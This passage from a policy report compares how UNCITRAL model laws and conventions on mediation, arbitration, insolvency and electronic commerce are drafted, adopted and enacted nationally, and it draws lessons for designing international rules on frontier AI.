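The two texts also differ in scope. The convention covers receivables, so it offers little to a government that wants to help small businesses borrow against their equipment. The model law also includes the convention's principles, as the UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Secured Transactions* (2016) notes. The resolution recommended that states keep considering the convention, but a state that enacts the model law has less reason to do so.

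The convention has never entered into force. According to UNCITRAL's *Status* page, five states must join, and only Liberia and the United States have. The United States signed in 2003 and ratified almost sixteen years later, declaring that it would not be bound by one chapter. Liberia joined in September 2005, the same day it joined at least four other UNCITRAL conventions, so it may have been motivated more by a general effort to catch up on treaties than by an interest in receivables.

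Long waits to enter into force are a real disadvantage of treaties. Four of the 13 conventions in UNCITRAL's overview are not yet in force, and the oldest of those four dates from 1988. A low ratification threshold reduces the problem. The Singapore Convention needed only three ratifications and entered into force 13 months after it opened for signature.

### Mediation and the OHADA effect

The model law on mediation leads the convention by 33 states to 23. That lead depends on a single decision in Conakry, Guinea, in November 2017, which accounts for 17 of the 33 enactments.

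That decision was the adoption of a uniform act on mediation by the Organization for the Harmonization of Business Law in Africa, known by its French initials as OHADA. The organisation has 17 members, mostly in Central and West Africa, with about 200 million inhabitants in total, according to Mondaq's *OHADA's 17 African States Adopt the Uniform Act on Mediation*. Its uniform acts apply directly in every member state, much as an EU regulation does. UNCITRAL therefore lists each member as a separate enactment. (Its page wrongly attaches the OHADA note to Nicaragua and leaves it off Equatorial Guinea.)

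If the uniform act counts as one decision, the model law's total falls from 33 to 17 and the convention leads by six. Counting all 17 countries under the act makes sense for a company that wants to know where it will find familiar mediation rules. But that number is far too high for predicting whether governments will choose to adopt a model law, because no parliament in those countries had to pass the act.

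OHADA's members accept its uniform acts because a treaty binds them to. More than half of the states on the mediation list therefore have the model law's rules through a treaty organisation. A regional body can spread a model law quickly by bringing in many countries at once, but these adoptions are poor evidence that states would rather do without treaties.

OHADA also affects the total for UNCITRAL's model law on cross-border insolvency. Block-Lieb and Halliday (2015), in *Less is More in International Private Law*, counted 20 countries with the law. By the end of 2024 there were 60, and 17 of the 40 additions were OHADA members.

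The dates weaken the model law's lead further. The figure of 33 belongs mostly to the 2002 version, which has had 24 years to spread. UNCITRAL marks only one law as based on the 2018 text, from the US state of Georgia. Since 2018 the Singapore Convention has gained 23 parties, most recently Mauritius, which ratified it on 17 August (UNCITRAL, *Mauritius ratifies the Singapore Convention on Mediation*, 2026). The single enactment understates interest in the 2018 text, because states that already had a mediation law had little reason to pass another. Even so, the convention is well ahead of where the 2002 version was at the same age.

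Signing the convention was much easier than ratifying it. Forty-six states signed on the first day, 7 August 2019, and 16 of them have since become parties. Six OHADA members have signed, but none has ratified. Honduras is the only state on both lists, so between them the two texts have reached 55 states.

### Arbitration

Almost twice as many states have joined the New York Convention as have adopted the arbitration model law, and the convention's 27-year head start does not explain the whole difference. All 93 states on the model law list are also parties to the convention, and another 79 parties are not on the list.

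The model law helps a country run arbitrations well on its own territory, while the convention requires a country's courts to enforce awards made elsewhere and, as UNCITRAL explains, to turn away a party that sues after agreeing to arbitrate. An exporter gains little from a well-run arbitration at home if its customer's assets are in a country whose courts ignore the award, so the exporter's government has good reason to want other governments to promise enforcement.

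The Singapore Convention offers a similar benefit, which Schnabel, in *A Framework for the Cross-Border Recognition and Enforcement of Mediated Settlements*, likens to what the New York Convention provides for arbitral awards. The treaty has spread faster than the model law on both subjects where it secures enforcement abroad, but the model law has spread faster on electronic commerce and secured lending, where a country can gain a good deal by improving its own law.

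One would expect this pattern if states wanted treaties mainly when they needed something from each other. But four pairs is a small sample, and cross-border insolvency does not quite fit. Under that model law, courts recognise insolvency proceedings in other countries, and 60 states have adopted it without a treaty to guarantee the same treatment in return. Perhaps they think helping foreign creditors attracts investment whatever other countries do.

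### How the choice of form affects the record

Legal form alone does not predict how many states will adopt a text, because adoption varies widely among both treaties and model laws. In May 2014 the New York Convention had 149 parties, the convention on the sale of goods had 80, the Hamburg Rules on carriage by sea had 34, and the receivables convention had one. Adoption of model laws ranges from 93 states for arbitration to 11 for secured lending.

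UNCITRAL also did not choose between model laws and treaties at random. International bodies relied on conventions for most of a century, and Block-Lieb and Halliday describe UNCITRAL's use of a wider range of texts from the late 1960s. They argue that this flexibility helps delegates reach consensus and makes states more willing and able to implement the result. If delegates choose a model law when they expect governments to insist on changes, its adoption record partly reflects that choice. Had they attempted a treaty on the same subject, they might have failed to agree on one, or no state might have joined it.

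Mediation comes closest to a controlled comparison, because UNCITRAL prepared the convention and the amended model law together. According to the Singapore Convention website, UNCITRAL did this to suit countries with different levels of experience with mediation. But the two texts offer different things, so the convention's lead does not prove that the same rules would spread faster as a treaty than as a model law.

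The international procedure is slightly quicker for a model law than for a treaty. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) can adopt a model law itself, whereas its conventions generally go to the General Assembly, as the Hague Conference on Private International Law notes (HCCH, 2026). UNCITRAL finished the text of the Singapore Convention in June 2018, for example, and states could sign it in August 2019.

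The burden of joining could matter much more for frontier AI than it has in trade law. A treaty that sent inspectors into laboratories would need money, staff and access to secrets, none of which the electronic commerce convention requires. A model law would avoid these inspections, but a country that enacted it properly would still have to fund a competent regulator. The trade record is therefore a weak guide to how quickly states would adopt either.

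### Cybercrime and North American uniform acts

The influence of a treaty can be hard to separate from that of a model law. For example, the Council of Europe opened its Budapest Convention on Cybercrime for signature in 2001. In 2002 the Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British territories, produced a model law on computer crime that drew heavily on the convention.

Most states outside the Council of Europe need an invitation to join the Budapest Convention, but they can copy its offences into their own criminal codes without permission. A Commonwealth country's law against hacking may therefore take its wording from the model law, from a treaty the country has not joined, or from both. Counting such a law as a success for the model law alone would repeat the mistake made with Australia's electronic commerce laws.

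A country that copies the Budapest Convention into its own law does not get all the benefits of joining it. Parties must help one another obtain electronic evidence, and a country cannot gain a right to that help by passing a statute. This difference would also matter for AI incidents if investigators needed records from a developer in another country.

Comparing uniform acts in the United States holds the legal form constant. A national conference of commissioners drafts the acts, and each state legislature decides whether to pass them, much as a national parliament does with a model law. The commissioners adopted an act on electronic transactions in 1999 and one on mediation in 2001. UNCITRAL includes both in its lists because its model laws influenced them.

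The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act spread very quickly. Thirty-eight states had passed it by the end of 2001, and every state except New York has it now. Only 11 states and the District of Columbia have passed the Uniform Mediation Act in 25 years, most recently Hawaii in 2013. Both are model laws that the same commissioners wrote for the same legislatures, so the choice between a treaty and a model law cannot explain the difference.

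Congress gave states a reason to adopt the electronic transactions act. Its E-SIGN Act of 2000 set federal rules for electronic signatures and let states displace them by passing the uniform act. A state that did nothing was left with the federal rules. Countries can't put this kind of pressure on one another, although a large market's conditions for access might have a similar effect.

Canada shows the same contrast, though it had no E-SIGN Act. All 13 provinces and territories have laws based on a 1999 uniform act on electronic commerce, and 11 had passed theirs by the end of 2001. Only Nova Scotia and Ontario have passed the 2005 uniform act on mediation. A plausible reason is that companies selling online needed their contracts to be enforceable everywhere, while a mediation usually takes place under one province's law.

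### What the United States and China have adopted

The United States and China, whose choices matter most for frontier AI, have not consistently preferred either form.

| Subject | United States: model law | United States: convention | China: model law | China: convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic commerce | 49 states | not signed | national law, 2004 | signed, not ratified |
| Secured lending | not listed | ratified | not listed | not signed |
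| Mediation | 12 states | signed, not ratified | not listed | signed, not ratified |
| Arbitration | 8 states | party | Hong Kong and Macao | party |

In the United States, state legislatures have done most of the enacting of these four model laws. Relying on them would be a problem for a rule that only the federal government can enforce, such as an export control. But Congress is not opposed to model laws in principle, since it has enacted UNCITRAL's text on cross-border insolvency.

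China has passed a national electronic commerce law based on the model law, and has signed but not ratified the conventions on electronic commerce and mediation. Both countries have nationally adopted only one of the eight texts in the four pairs, the New York Convention, which is a treaty.

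## How a model law is drafted

Whether states adopt a text seems to depend more on its subject than on its legal form, so the drafters' choice of what to cover matters a great deal. UNCITRAL's delegates normally decide by consensus, so if an important country cannot accept a provision, the others usually have to change or drop it.

### From a proposal to a published text

UNCITRAL works at three levels (UNCITRAL, 2013). The Commission, made up of states elected by the General Assembly, meets once a year to choose topics and adopt finished texts. Working groups, open to every member state, do most of the drafting. A small secretariat of lawyers researches the topics and prepares the drafts that delegates debate.

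A topic can come from a government, another international organisation, a conference of practitioners or problems with an existing text. The secretariat usually explores it before the Commission gives it to a working group. UNCITRAL's *Work programme of the Commission* (2026) lists several topics at this stage. The secretariat has already written a possible model text for one of them, organisations that run partly on shared software, and suggests inviting interested countries to test it in a "sandbox", a controlled trial, before anyone adopts it.

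Delegates often leave the choice between a treaty and a model law until they know what the text will contain. The working group on cross-border insolvency considered a treaty, model provisions for a treaty, and model provisions for national laws. According to UNCITRAL's *Report of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law* (1997), most delegates thought flexible model legislation would modernise national laws soonest. Their view prevailed over objections from other delegates that cooperation between courts needs reciprocity, which only a treaty could secure because a state can depart from a model law when enacting it.

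A UNCITRAL working group normally meets for one week twice a year. Until 2001, three groups met for two weeks at a time. UNCITRAL then doubled the number of groups and halved the length of sessions so that it could cover more subjects and busy delegates could attend, according to its *Background documentation* (2026). The Commission keeps deadlines flexible because it does not want haste to lower the quality of its texts. A session on arbitration in February 2025 drew 44 member states, including the United States, China and Russia, along with 13 other states and about 30 non-governmental organisations. Observers can speak, but only members make decisions, and they can vote if consensus fails.

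The model law on automated contracting, which covers contracts that computer systems make or carry out, is a well-documented example. The dates below come from the guide UNCITRAL (2025) published with the text.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | After a Czech proposal on AI and smart contracts, the Commission asks the secretariat to explore legal issues in the digital economy |
| 2021 | The Commission puts automated contracting on its work programme |
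| April 2022 | A working group discusses what the project should cover |
| July 2022 | The Commission refers the topic to the group for drafting |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | The group works on it at three one-week sessions |
| 11 July 2024 | The Commission adopts the model law by consensus |
| 4 December 2024 | The General Assembly recommends it to states |

The project took six years from the first request to adoption, but only two from the referral to adoption. The group held three drafting sessions, totalling 15 days, and also had to cover another topic in that time. It agreed on principles first, and the secretariat recast them as articles after the third session.

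OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four weeks after the first of those sessions ended. The delegates were already avoiding rules tied to a particular technology, so they did not have to start again. It is harder to make a rule on frontier AI neutral in this way, because the rule has to identify the models it covers.

Other projects take longer. In 2021 the Commission referred to a working group the question of which country's law applies in an insolvency. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group V (Insolvency Law)* (2026) shows that delegates were still considering a draft model law in April 2026. Budget cuts may slow the work further. In July 2025 France's ambassador told the Commission that UNCITRAL was about to lose seven of its 30 posts.

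The General Assembly's resolution is not binding on states. The one on automated contracting recommends that states give the model law "favourable consideration" when they revise their legislation, and invites states that use it to tell the Commission. A ministry will probably find the accompanying guide to enactment more useful. Such guides explain each article and the policy choices behind it, and help governments judge which provisions they may need to change.

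### Drafting tools

UNCITRAL uses square brackets in two ways. In a working draft, they mark wording that delegates have not settled. A February 2025 draft, for example, referred to arbitral awards "[in electronic form] [electronically] [in forms other than in hard copy paper]". In a finished model law, brackets mark something that each state must fill in or decide for itself. The simplest are blanks for names. Article 4 of the insolvency model law is headed "[Competent court or authority]", and each state inserts its own.

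Brackets can also enclose an optional provision. Under Article 5 of the automated contracting law, a court may not refuse to recognise a contract merely because no human reviewed its formation. A bracketed paragraph extends the rule to contracts that a computer system performs, and a footnote says that states wanting this extension "may wish to enact this provision". A state can omit the paragraph and still follow the model.

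Drafters can print alternative clauses when delegations cannot agree on one. The 2006 version of the arbitration model law has two versions of Article 7, labelled Option I and Option II. Only Option I requires an arbitration agreement to be in writing. Printing both lets delegations finish the negotiation, but the countries that enact the law will differ on the point from the start.

Exclusions are riskier because the state decides how much of a rule not to apply. Block-Lieb and Halliday cite an example from the electronic commerce model law: "The provisions of this article do not apply to the following: [.....]". The article itself does not limit what a legislature can put in the blank.

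Another tool is a clause to guide judges. When they interpret the automated contracting law, "regard is to be had to its international origin" and to the need for uniform application, so they should look at how foreign courts have read the same words before relying on local habits. UNCITRAL helps by publishing summaries of cases on its texts. But Block-Lieb and Halliday think a similar clause in the insolvency law offers little guarantee of uniformity, because no international court can correct a national one.

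### Article 23 and how a convention differs

Article 23 of the insolvency model law shows how a fixed rule and a blank work together. Suppose a company in country A goes bankrupt nine months after its director gave the company's warehouse in country B to his brother. A liquidator from B could ask a court there to reverse the gift and recover the warehouse for the creditors, but a liquidator from A might have no right to bring the case.

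Under Article 23(1), once a court in B has recognised the bankruptcy in A, "the foreign representative has standing to initiate" certain actions. In place of a list of those actions, the article has a bracketed instruction for B's drafters to "refer to the types of action" that a local liquidator can already use to undo transactions that harm creditors. B's drafters might therefore write "an action under sections 40 to 46 of the Insolvency Act".

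The fixed words let A's liquidator bring a claim in B's courts, but B's existing law determines what the liquidator can win there. If B's courts can reverse gifts from the previous two years, the creditors get the warehouse. In a third country whose courts can go back only six months, the creditors would lose, even though both countries enacted Article 23 faithfully.

A convention usually leaves less open than a model law. Block-Lieb and Halliday observe that most conventions have precise, imperative provisions, so that a state can see what it is agreeing to. Article III of the New York Convention begins: "Each Contracting State shall recognize arbitral awards as binding and enforce them". This "shall" binds the state itself, and other parties to the convention can object if the state does not comply. Model laws also use "shall", but to bind courts, officials and companies once a parliament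 has passed the law.

A legislature can alter any part of a model law, even parts the drafters did not mark as optional, whereas UNCITRAL's conventions allow few reservations or none. Drafters can still give states some choice within a convention. The Rotterdam Rules, a convention on carrying goods by sea, have chapters on jurisdiction and arbitration that bind only states that opt into them. The Cape Town Convention on finance for mobile equipment has separate protocols for aircraft, trains and spacecraft, and a state joins the main text and at least one protocol.

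A convention also ends with final clauses, which cover how to join, how many ratifications bring it into force, which reservations it allows and how a party can leave. The Rotterdam Rules, for example, need 20 ratifications to enter into force. A model law needs no such clauses, because no state joins it.

### Asking for less

Block-Lieb and Halliday identify five ways UNCITRAL makes its texts flexible. They compare UNCITRAL's 1997 insolvency model law with the EU's 2000 insolvency regulation, which bound 27 countries.

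- Discretion is the freedom to vary or refuse a rule. The model law leaves much more of it to states, as Article 23 shows.
- Audience is the group to which a text is addressed. Legislatures decide whether to enact the model law, but drafters can also pass choices to judges through open standards, or to companies through rules that they can exclude by contract.
- Direction gets no section of its own in the essay, but seems to mean how far a text commits states to one policy goal. The EU regulation allowed later proceedings in a second country only for winding up the business there. The model law leaves room to rescue it.
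- Detail is the precision of the rules. Annexes to the EU regulation list the national proceedings it covers, while the model law has only general definitions.
- Breadth is the number of subjects. The regulation covers which court may open a case, which law applies, the enforcement of judgments and the recognition of foreign proceedings. The model law deals mainly with the last.

Block-Lieb and Halliday argue that UNCITRAL achieved more by making its model law on cross-border insolvency less ambitious. The law had to work alongside very different legal systems, and delegates would probably not have agreed on jurisdiction or applicable law. The United States was unlikely to join a project that did not recognise its procedure for rescuing bankrupt companies, which few other countries had in the 1990s. The drafters therefore made the law cover both rescue and liquidation, without favouring either.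 UNCITRAL recommended rescue over liquidation in a separate 2004 guide. The United States enacted the model law in 2005, and other countries followed.

This account explains convincingly how the delegates reached agreement, but it is weaker as proof that a fuller text would have failed. Block-Lieb and Halliday suggest that a convention might have gone unused, though nobody tried one. The EU regulation does not help settle this either, because its member states did not each choose whether to adopt it.

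UNCITRAL's 1997 model law did not expressly require courts to enforce foreign insolvency judgments, and in 2012 the UK Supreme Court refused to read that duty into Britain's version. UNCITRAL filled the gap with a separate model law in 2018. In April 2026, delegates were considering a draft on applicable law, another subject left out in 1997. An omission that makes agreement possible can therefore last for decades, which would be hard to accept if the missing part were the one that prevented serious harm.

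### Minimum conditions in a voluntary text

A model law's minimum conditions are the provisions that a national law must contain to count as an enactment of the model. No state has to enact the model, but a law without these provisions cannot carry the model's name or receive any benefit that depends on the name.

UNCITRAL sets no such conditions. It encourages states to make as few changes as possible, more firmly for some texts than for others. The arbitration model law is a set of interdependent articles, so UNCITRAL recommends very few amendments. The electronic commerce law is more a set of principles, and states have combined its provisions in different ways. This advice is not a test that a national law could fail, and UNCITRAL's standard for listing enactments is too loose to serve as one.

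A stricter text needs a fixed core, marked options and someone to decide whether a law conforms. The core contains the rules the law needs to work. The options show where a state can choose, and a good drafter limits the choice. For example, a reporting rule might set the deadline as "within [a period of no more than 72] hours". A country that required reports within 24 hours would conform, but one that allowed a month would not.

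Who decides whether a state's law counts as an enactment of the model matters as much as the wording. Governments could give the job to the organisation that wrote the model, a committee of enacting states or the national authority that grants the benefit. The organisation has a reason to be lenient if it wants to report many enactments, a committee may protect its own members, and national authorities may reach different answers about the same law.

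The decision-maker also needs to know whether to compare the wording of the law or its effect. Comparing wording is quick, but it penalises a country that changes terms to fit its legal system. Comparing effect allows for such changes but requires studying the country's courts and regulators as well as its statute. For Article 23, a sensible test would require that foreign liquidators have the right to sue, and accept whichever actions the country already lets its own liquidators bring.

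Under conditional commencement, a law takes effect only when other countries have passed "equivalent" laws, so someone must decide what is equivalent. Without minimum conditions, a government could delay its own law indefinitely by finding fault with everyone else's, or a rival could bring that law into force by passing one with no real requirements.

### A low floor or a high one

Stricter minimum conditions make each enactment of a model law worth more, but fewer countries may enact it. Suppose six countries host AI developers, and all six would accept a duty to report incidents, but only two would also accept independent testing before release. If reporting is worth 1 point in each country and testing another 3, a model law that requires only reporting yields 6 points, and one that requires both yields 8.

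A text with two levels scores higher. All six countries enact the reporting duty for 6 points, and two add the optional testing chapter for 6 more, making 12. The Rotterdam Rules use the same technique for their opt-in chapters. However, a country that would have accepted testing as part of the core may choose the lower level if both levels carry the same name. If both countries that add testing did that, the total would fall back to 6. Drafters can make this less likely by giving the levels different names and listing the countries that adopt each one separately.

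Adding up points works when harm is roughly proportional to the number of unregulated developers. It misleads when one developer could cause a catastrophe, because four countries without a testing rule might leave almost as much danger as six. In that case, a strict minimum standard does little until nearly all the host countries accept it, and a weak one may do little however many accept it. Drafters would do better to ask what the least willing host country would accept, and whether that would reduce the danger enough to matter.

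### Revising the text

The New York Convention, a treaty, and UNCITRAL's model law on arbitration both date from a time when awards were on paper. UNCITRAL wanted courts to accept electronic awards, and in 2024 it assigned the work to a working group. In October 2025 the group approved additions to Articles 2, 31 and 35 of the model law, according to UNCITRAL's records. For the convention, it approved a recommendation on interpretation instead of an amendment. UNCITRAL adopted both in July 2026, according to its announcement.

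UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group II (Dispute Settlement)* (2025) records a debate over the recommendation that shows why old treaties are awkward to update. One objection was that UNCITRAL does not represent the convention's 172 parties. Some delegates wanted detailed criteria, to avoid "a facade of uniformity", while others feared that prescriptive wording would look like a binding amendment. Another concern was that courts would not refer to a text that merely exhorted them.

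A judge in any of the 172 parties can use the recommendation at once, or ignore it. The new model law articles are clearer, but they do not change any country's law until its legislature adopts them. Revising a model law is therefore easy for the drafters, but national parliaments must then enact the changes, and many may not, as with the 2018 changes to the mediation law. After several revisions, countries that have all enacted the model law may be following different versions.

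Model laws can also be slow to revise. UNCITRAL decided in 2004 to update its 1994 model law on procurement and finished in 2011. By 2026, its secretariat was proposing further updates.

A faster method is to revise the guide without changing the articles. The insolvency law gives most weight to proceedings in the country of a company's "centre of main interests", a phrase it does not define. Court decisions exposed problems with the phrase, so UNCITRAL revised the guide in 2013 and added "and Interpretation" to its title, as UNCITRAL's *The Judicial Perspective* notes. No parliament had to act, but judges do not have to follow a guide, so this method is better for clarifying a rule than for changing one.

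### Common drafting failures

Leaving a decisive term undefined can cause problems, as it did with "centre of main interests". An early sign is that two delegations both support a clause but disagree about how it would apply to a particular company. Courts will have to settle that disagreement if the drafters do not.

A blank can also be too open or have nothing to refer to. The exclusions clause in the electronic commerce law is too open because its bracket sets no limit on what a state can insert. Article 23 of the insolvency law has nothing to refer to in a country where local liquidators cannot reverse harmful transactions, so it gives the foreign liquidator a right to bring actions that do not exist there. Drafters can find this problem by asking lawyers from several legal systems to fill in every bracket before the text is final.

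Some rules become outdated because they describe current technology. The automated contracting law avoids the term "smart contracts" for this reason, as people commonly associate it with one type of database. A rule may become outdated if its definitions include a product category or technical method, or if it contains a number that the drafters already expect to change.

Translation causes failures that are harder to see. The language versions of the New York Convention differed slightly, and in 2006, 48 years after the convention was adopted, UNCITRAL issued a recommendation largely to deal with the consequences. UNCITRAL now often convenes drafting groups from all six official UN languages while delegates are still negotiating. If a phrase has no natural equivalent in one of those languages, delegates who agreed on the wording may still have different rules in mind.

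## Turning the text into national law, and measuring what survives

Once UNCITRAL has published a model law, ministry lawyers in each country that wants to adopt it have to fit it into a legal system that the drafters may hardly have considered. Many of the lawyers' choices change what the law does. The model law on cross-border insolvency is the best example, because researchers have studied both how countries enacted it and how courts have applied it.

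### From model text to working law

Transposition starts with lawyers comparing each article with the country's existing law and marking which rules the country already has, which are missing and which would clash. Under the insolvency model law, for example, a court's recognition of a foreign bankruptcy as the main one triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors from suing the company or seizing its local assets. Mevorach (2011), in *On the Road to Universalism*, points out that a bankruptcy petition in South Korea does not bring an automatic stay even for a Korean company. Korea's version of the model law also omits the automatic stay, so a foreign liquidator has to apply for a stay.

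The lawyers then choose a legal form. A statute takes longer to pass, but it can create new duties and penalties. Ministers can make regulations much faster if parliament has already given them the power. In Britain, an act of 2000 authorised ministers to give effect to the model law on insolvency, and they did so by regulations in 2006. The United States added a chapter to its Bankruptcy Code, Canada amended an existing statute and Japan passed a separate one. The University of Nottingham's *A new international instrument for the recognition and enforcement of insolvency-related judgments* (2019) notes that countries can enact UNCITRAL's 2018 model law on insolvency judgments separately or work it into existing law. A separate act is easier for foreigners to find and compare. Merging the texts avoids contradictions, but makes it harder to see later what came from the model.

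Next the lawyers fill in the blanks in the text, which tie the new law to existing ones. Even the choice of court matters, because it affects how much experience judges get with the law. Japan sends all its recognition cases to the Tokyo District Court, so a few judges see every case. If a country named all its district courts, some judges would apply the law only once in their careers.

Naming an authority is easy in insolvency law because the courts already exist. A frontier AI law may need a regulator with engineers who can judge a developer's tests, the power to demand documents, and secure storage for them. A ministry could satisfy the model law's wording by naming its telecoms regulator without giving it extra staff.

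Parliament can then amend the bill, and a law that passes may still not take effect. Mevorach's list of adopters, taken from UNCITRAL, includes South Africa (2000) and the British Virgin Islands (2003), but neither had brought the provisions into force by the end of 2010.

Finally, many enactments copy the model's instruction that courts consider its international origin. Britain's regulations also expressly allow judges to consult UNCITRAL's guide and the working papers behind the text.

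### Treaties usually need the same work

A government that ratifies a treaty usually still has to take these steps. In some countries, courts can apply certain treaty provisions without a statute, which lawyers call direct effect. The Dutch constitution lets judges set aside an act of parliament that conflicts with such a provision. In Britain, Canada and Australia, a treaty generally creates no rights or duties that courts can enforce until the legislature passes a statute. Britain joined the New York Convention in 1975, but its judges enforce foreign arbitral awards under an Arbitration Act.

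The United States falls in between. Its constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but courts apply a treaty directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning that it operates without further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that a treaty obliged the country to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice, but held that Texas courts did not have to follow the judgment, because Congress had passed no law requiring them to.

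Direct effect also depends on a treaty's wording. A Dutch judge can apply a clause that requires courts to enforce arbitral awards, but can do little with one that requires each party to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures. Much of the Council of Europe's AI convention is worded the second way, so even a country whose constitution lets courts apply treaties directly would need new legislation or existing law to give it practical effect.

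Ratifying a treaty is therefore usually a step in addition to transposing it into national law. It can also make the timetable stricter. British governments normally get any necessary legislation through Parliament before they ratify, because otherwise the country could be in breach of the treaty from the first day.

### What enacting states changed

Many of the changes to the insolvency model law were deliberate. The table lists the main departures Mevorach records and what courts did in the company cases the study found.

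| Country | Departure from the model | What courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | No automatic stay | Granted a stay in all three cases |
| South Korea | No automatic stay | Granted a stay in both cases |
| Mexico | The stay blocks seizure of assets but not individual lawsuits | Recognised the foreign proceedings in the only case |
| Canada | Wider definition of secondary foreign proceedings, and no limit on the scope of later local ones | Recognised the foreign proceedings in all ten cases |

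Some states added a reciprocity condition that UNCITRAL's delegates had left out of the model law. South Africa's act covers only countries that its justice minister designates, and Mexico's law makes an exception where there is no international reciprocity. Such a clause can defeat the model law's purpose, because two countries that have enacted it won't help each other's liquidators if each is waiting for the other to cooperate first.

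A comparison of the British and American enactments, published in summary by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017), describes the experience with two sayings. "All politics is local" applies to legislatures, and "old habits die hard" applies mostly to judges. The model law does not say which country's law should govern a dispute, so judges have plenty of room to follow their old habits.

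### What the courts did with it

Sceptics expected judges to use that room to protect local creditors. Mevorach tested this prediction by collecting as many decisions as possible, up to the end of 2010, on requests to recognise or assist a foreign company's insolvency under the model law. The search produced 195 cases, all from eight of the 19 jurisdictions that had adopted the model law.

Courts recognised the foreign proceedings in 186 cases, or 95%. All nine failures were in the United States, and few of them look protectionist. In two, the parties agreed to drop the request, and in another the court gave the applicant time to file the correct papers. Only one refusal rested even partly on public policy, in a case where an Israeli receivership had violated an American stay.

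Recognition alone does local creditors fairly little harm. A court gives up more when it hands assets to a foreign liquidator, enforces a foreign court's orders or applies foreign law. Courts granted optional help in 108 of the 186 cases, and in 67 of those the help was of this stronger kind. In another 44 cases, Mevorach had too little information to tell whether the court had granted any. In 25 cases, courts let a foreign country take the lead in handling a corporate group that included a locally registered company.

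These figures are encouraging, but they come mostly from North America. American courts decided 146 of the 195 cases, and 50 of those concerned Canadian proceedings. American and Canadian courts had cooperated closely before either country enacted the model law. American courts also accounted for 58 of the 67 cases of stronger help. Courts in Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and Mexico accounted for none, but they had only nine cases between them.

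The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show how the same judges would have decided without the model law. It may also miss liquidators who never applied because they expected to lose. Researchers also disagree about what the numbers mean. Leong found that American courts gave the stronger help in about half of their cases and concluded that they were protecting local interests. Mevorach saw much the same figure as a sign of cooperation, because the right relief depends on the case and courts should not be expected to grant the maximum every time. Mevorach (2018) still judged the cooperative approach prevalent in practice, while acknowledging gaps.

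Japan's omission of the model law's automatic stay made little difference, since judges granted stays anyway, but its shorter list of remedies probably did more harm. In one case, a Tokyo court recognised the American reorganisation of the company Azabu Tatemono. The American court had discharged the company's debts, but nobody asked the Japanese court to give effect to the discharge, most likely because Japan's statute does not list it among the available kinds of relief. A second set of proceedings then opened in Japan to deal with local claims.

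### How shared case reports hold courts together

Countries that enact the same text can end up with different law. The insolvency model law requires courts to cooperate with foreign courts as far as possible, and American courts have enforced foreign orders under their version. In England, a Court of Appeal judge wrote in 2010 that such cooperation "should surely include enforcement", but decided the case on other grounds. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court ruled against enforcement, which the University of Nottingham describes as arguably a defection from the shared approach.

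UNCITRAL tries to limit such splits by publishing case summaries in a series called Case Law on UNCITRAL Texts (CLOUT). Suppose a judge in New Zealand has to decide where an investment fund registered in the Cayman Islands has its "centre of main interests". In a 2007 case about two Bear Stearns funds, a New York court found that their real centre was in the United States despite their Cayman registration, and refused recognition although nobody had objected. The New Zealand judge can adopt that reasoning or explain why it is wrong. Either way, the next judge has two decisions on the same point, and lawyers have a firmer basis for advising clients.

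A summary can persuade courts but not bind them. In the EU, the Court of Justice can settle a point for every member state. In 2006 it ruled that a company's centre depends on objective facts that outsiders can observe. Block-Lieb and Halliday note that this test became central to the EU's definition, although the regulation mentions it only in its preamble.

CLOUT is also incomplete. Mevorach had to rely on local lawyers to find cases in Japan, South Korea and Mexico. If a busy American court publishes far more decisions than other courts, its interpretation may become the common one simply because foreign judges can find it.

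A frontier AI law would make this harder. Regulators would make most of the important decisions, such as whether a developer's tests were adequate, and their reasons might include trade secrets or describe a dangerous capability. Enacting states could exchange confidential decisions and publish short versions, but companies and courts would have less to learn from.

### Scoring conformity

To measure how much of a model text survives in national law, governments can list its core provisions and count how many each country's law contains. This method can go wrong, as a hypothetical example shows.

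Suppose a model law on frontier AI has ten core provisions. Nine place duties on developers, and the tenth lets a regulator investigate and fine those who break them. Country A enacts all nine duties but drops the enforcement clause. Country B enacts six duties and the enforcement clause.

| Measure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions kept | 9 of 10 (90%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Score if enforcement counts five times | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
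| Duties that companies actually meet | 2.7 | 5.4 |

A is well ahead on a plain count, but giving the enforcement clause any weight above three reverses the order. Somebody has to choose that weight, and a government with a poor score will dispute the choice.

The last row shows how many duties companies would meet under each law, assuming they meet 30% when nobody can punish them and 90% when a regulator can. They would meet 2.7 of A's nine duties and 5.4 of B's six. Companies would meet more duties under A's law than under B's only if they met more than 60% of A's without any threat of punishment. Some developers might, but the law matters most for those that would not.

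A simpler solution is to make enforcement a minimum condition. A's law then fails outright, and nobody has to justify a weight of five rather than four. An adequate definition of a covered model should also be a minimum condition. Otherwise, a country could copy all ten provisions and score 100%, yet exempt every model its companies have built by setting the threshold above them.

The insolvency cases show that a score based on wording can mislead. Japan would lose a point for omitting the automatic stay, although its courts granted a stay every time. South Africa could score well for provisions that were not in force. A more informative assessment would record separately whether a provision is in the statute, whether it has taken effect, whether an authority has the staff to apply it, and what happened in actual cases. All but the first require access to officials and records, which is one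 reason states use peer review.

### Does adoption change conduct?

Even full conformity would not prove that a rule changed what anyone did. Most of the evidence on such effects concerns treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest review. It searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects statistically, and pooled the 82 that reported enough detail, which covered 53 treaties.

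Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties had no significant effect overall. In the review, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for ignoring them.

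Among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help. Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that enforcement here means a specific sanction or other consequence that a court, committee or similar body can impose. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated among a few countries also seemed to do better than those with hundreds of signatories, which is mildly encouraging for frontier AI because so few states host it.

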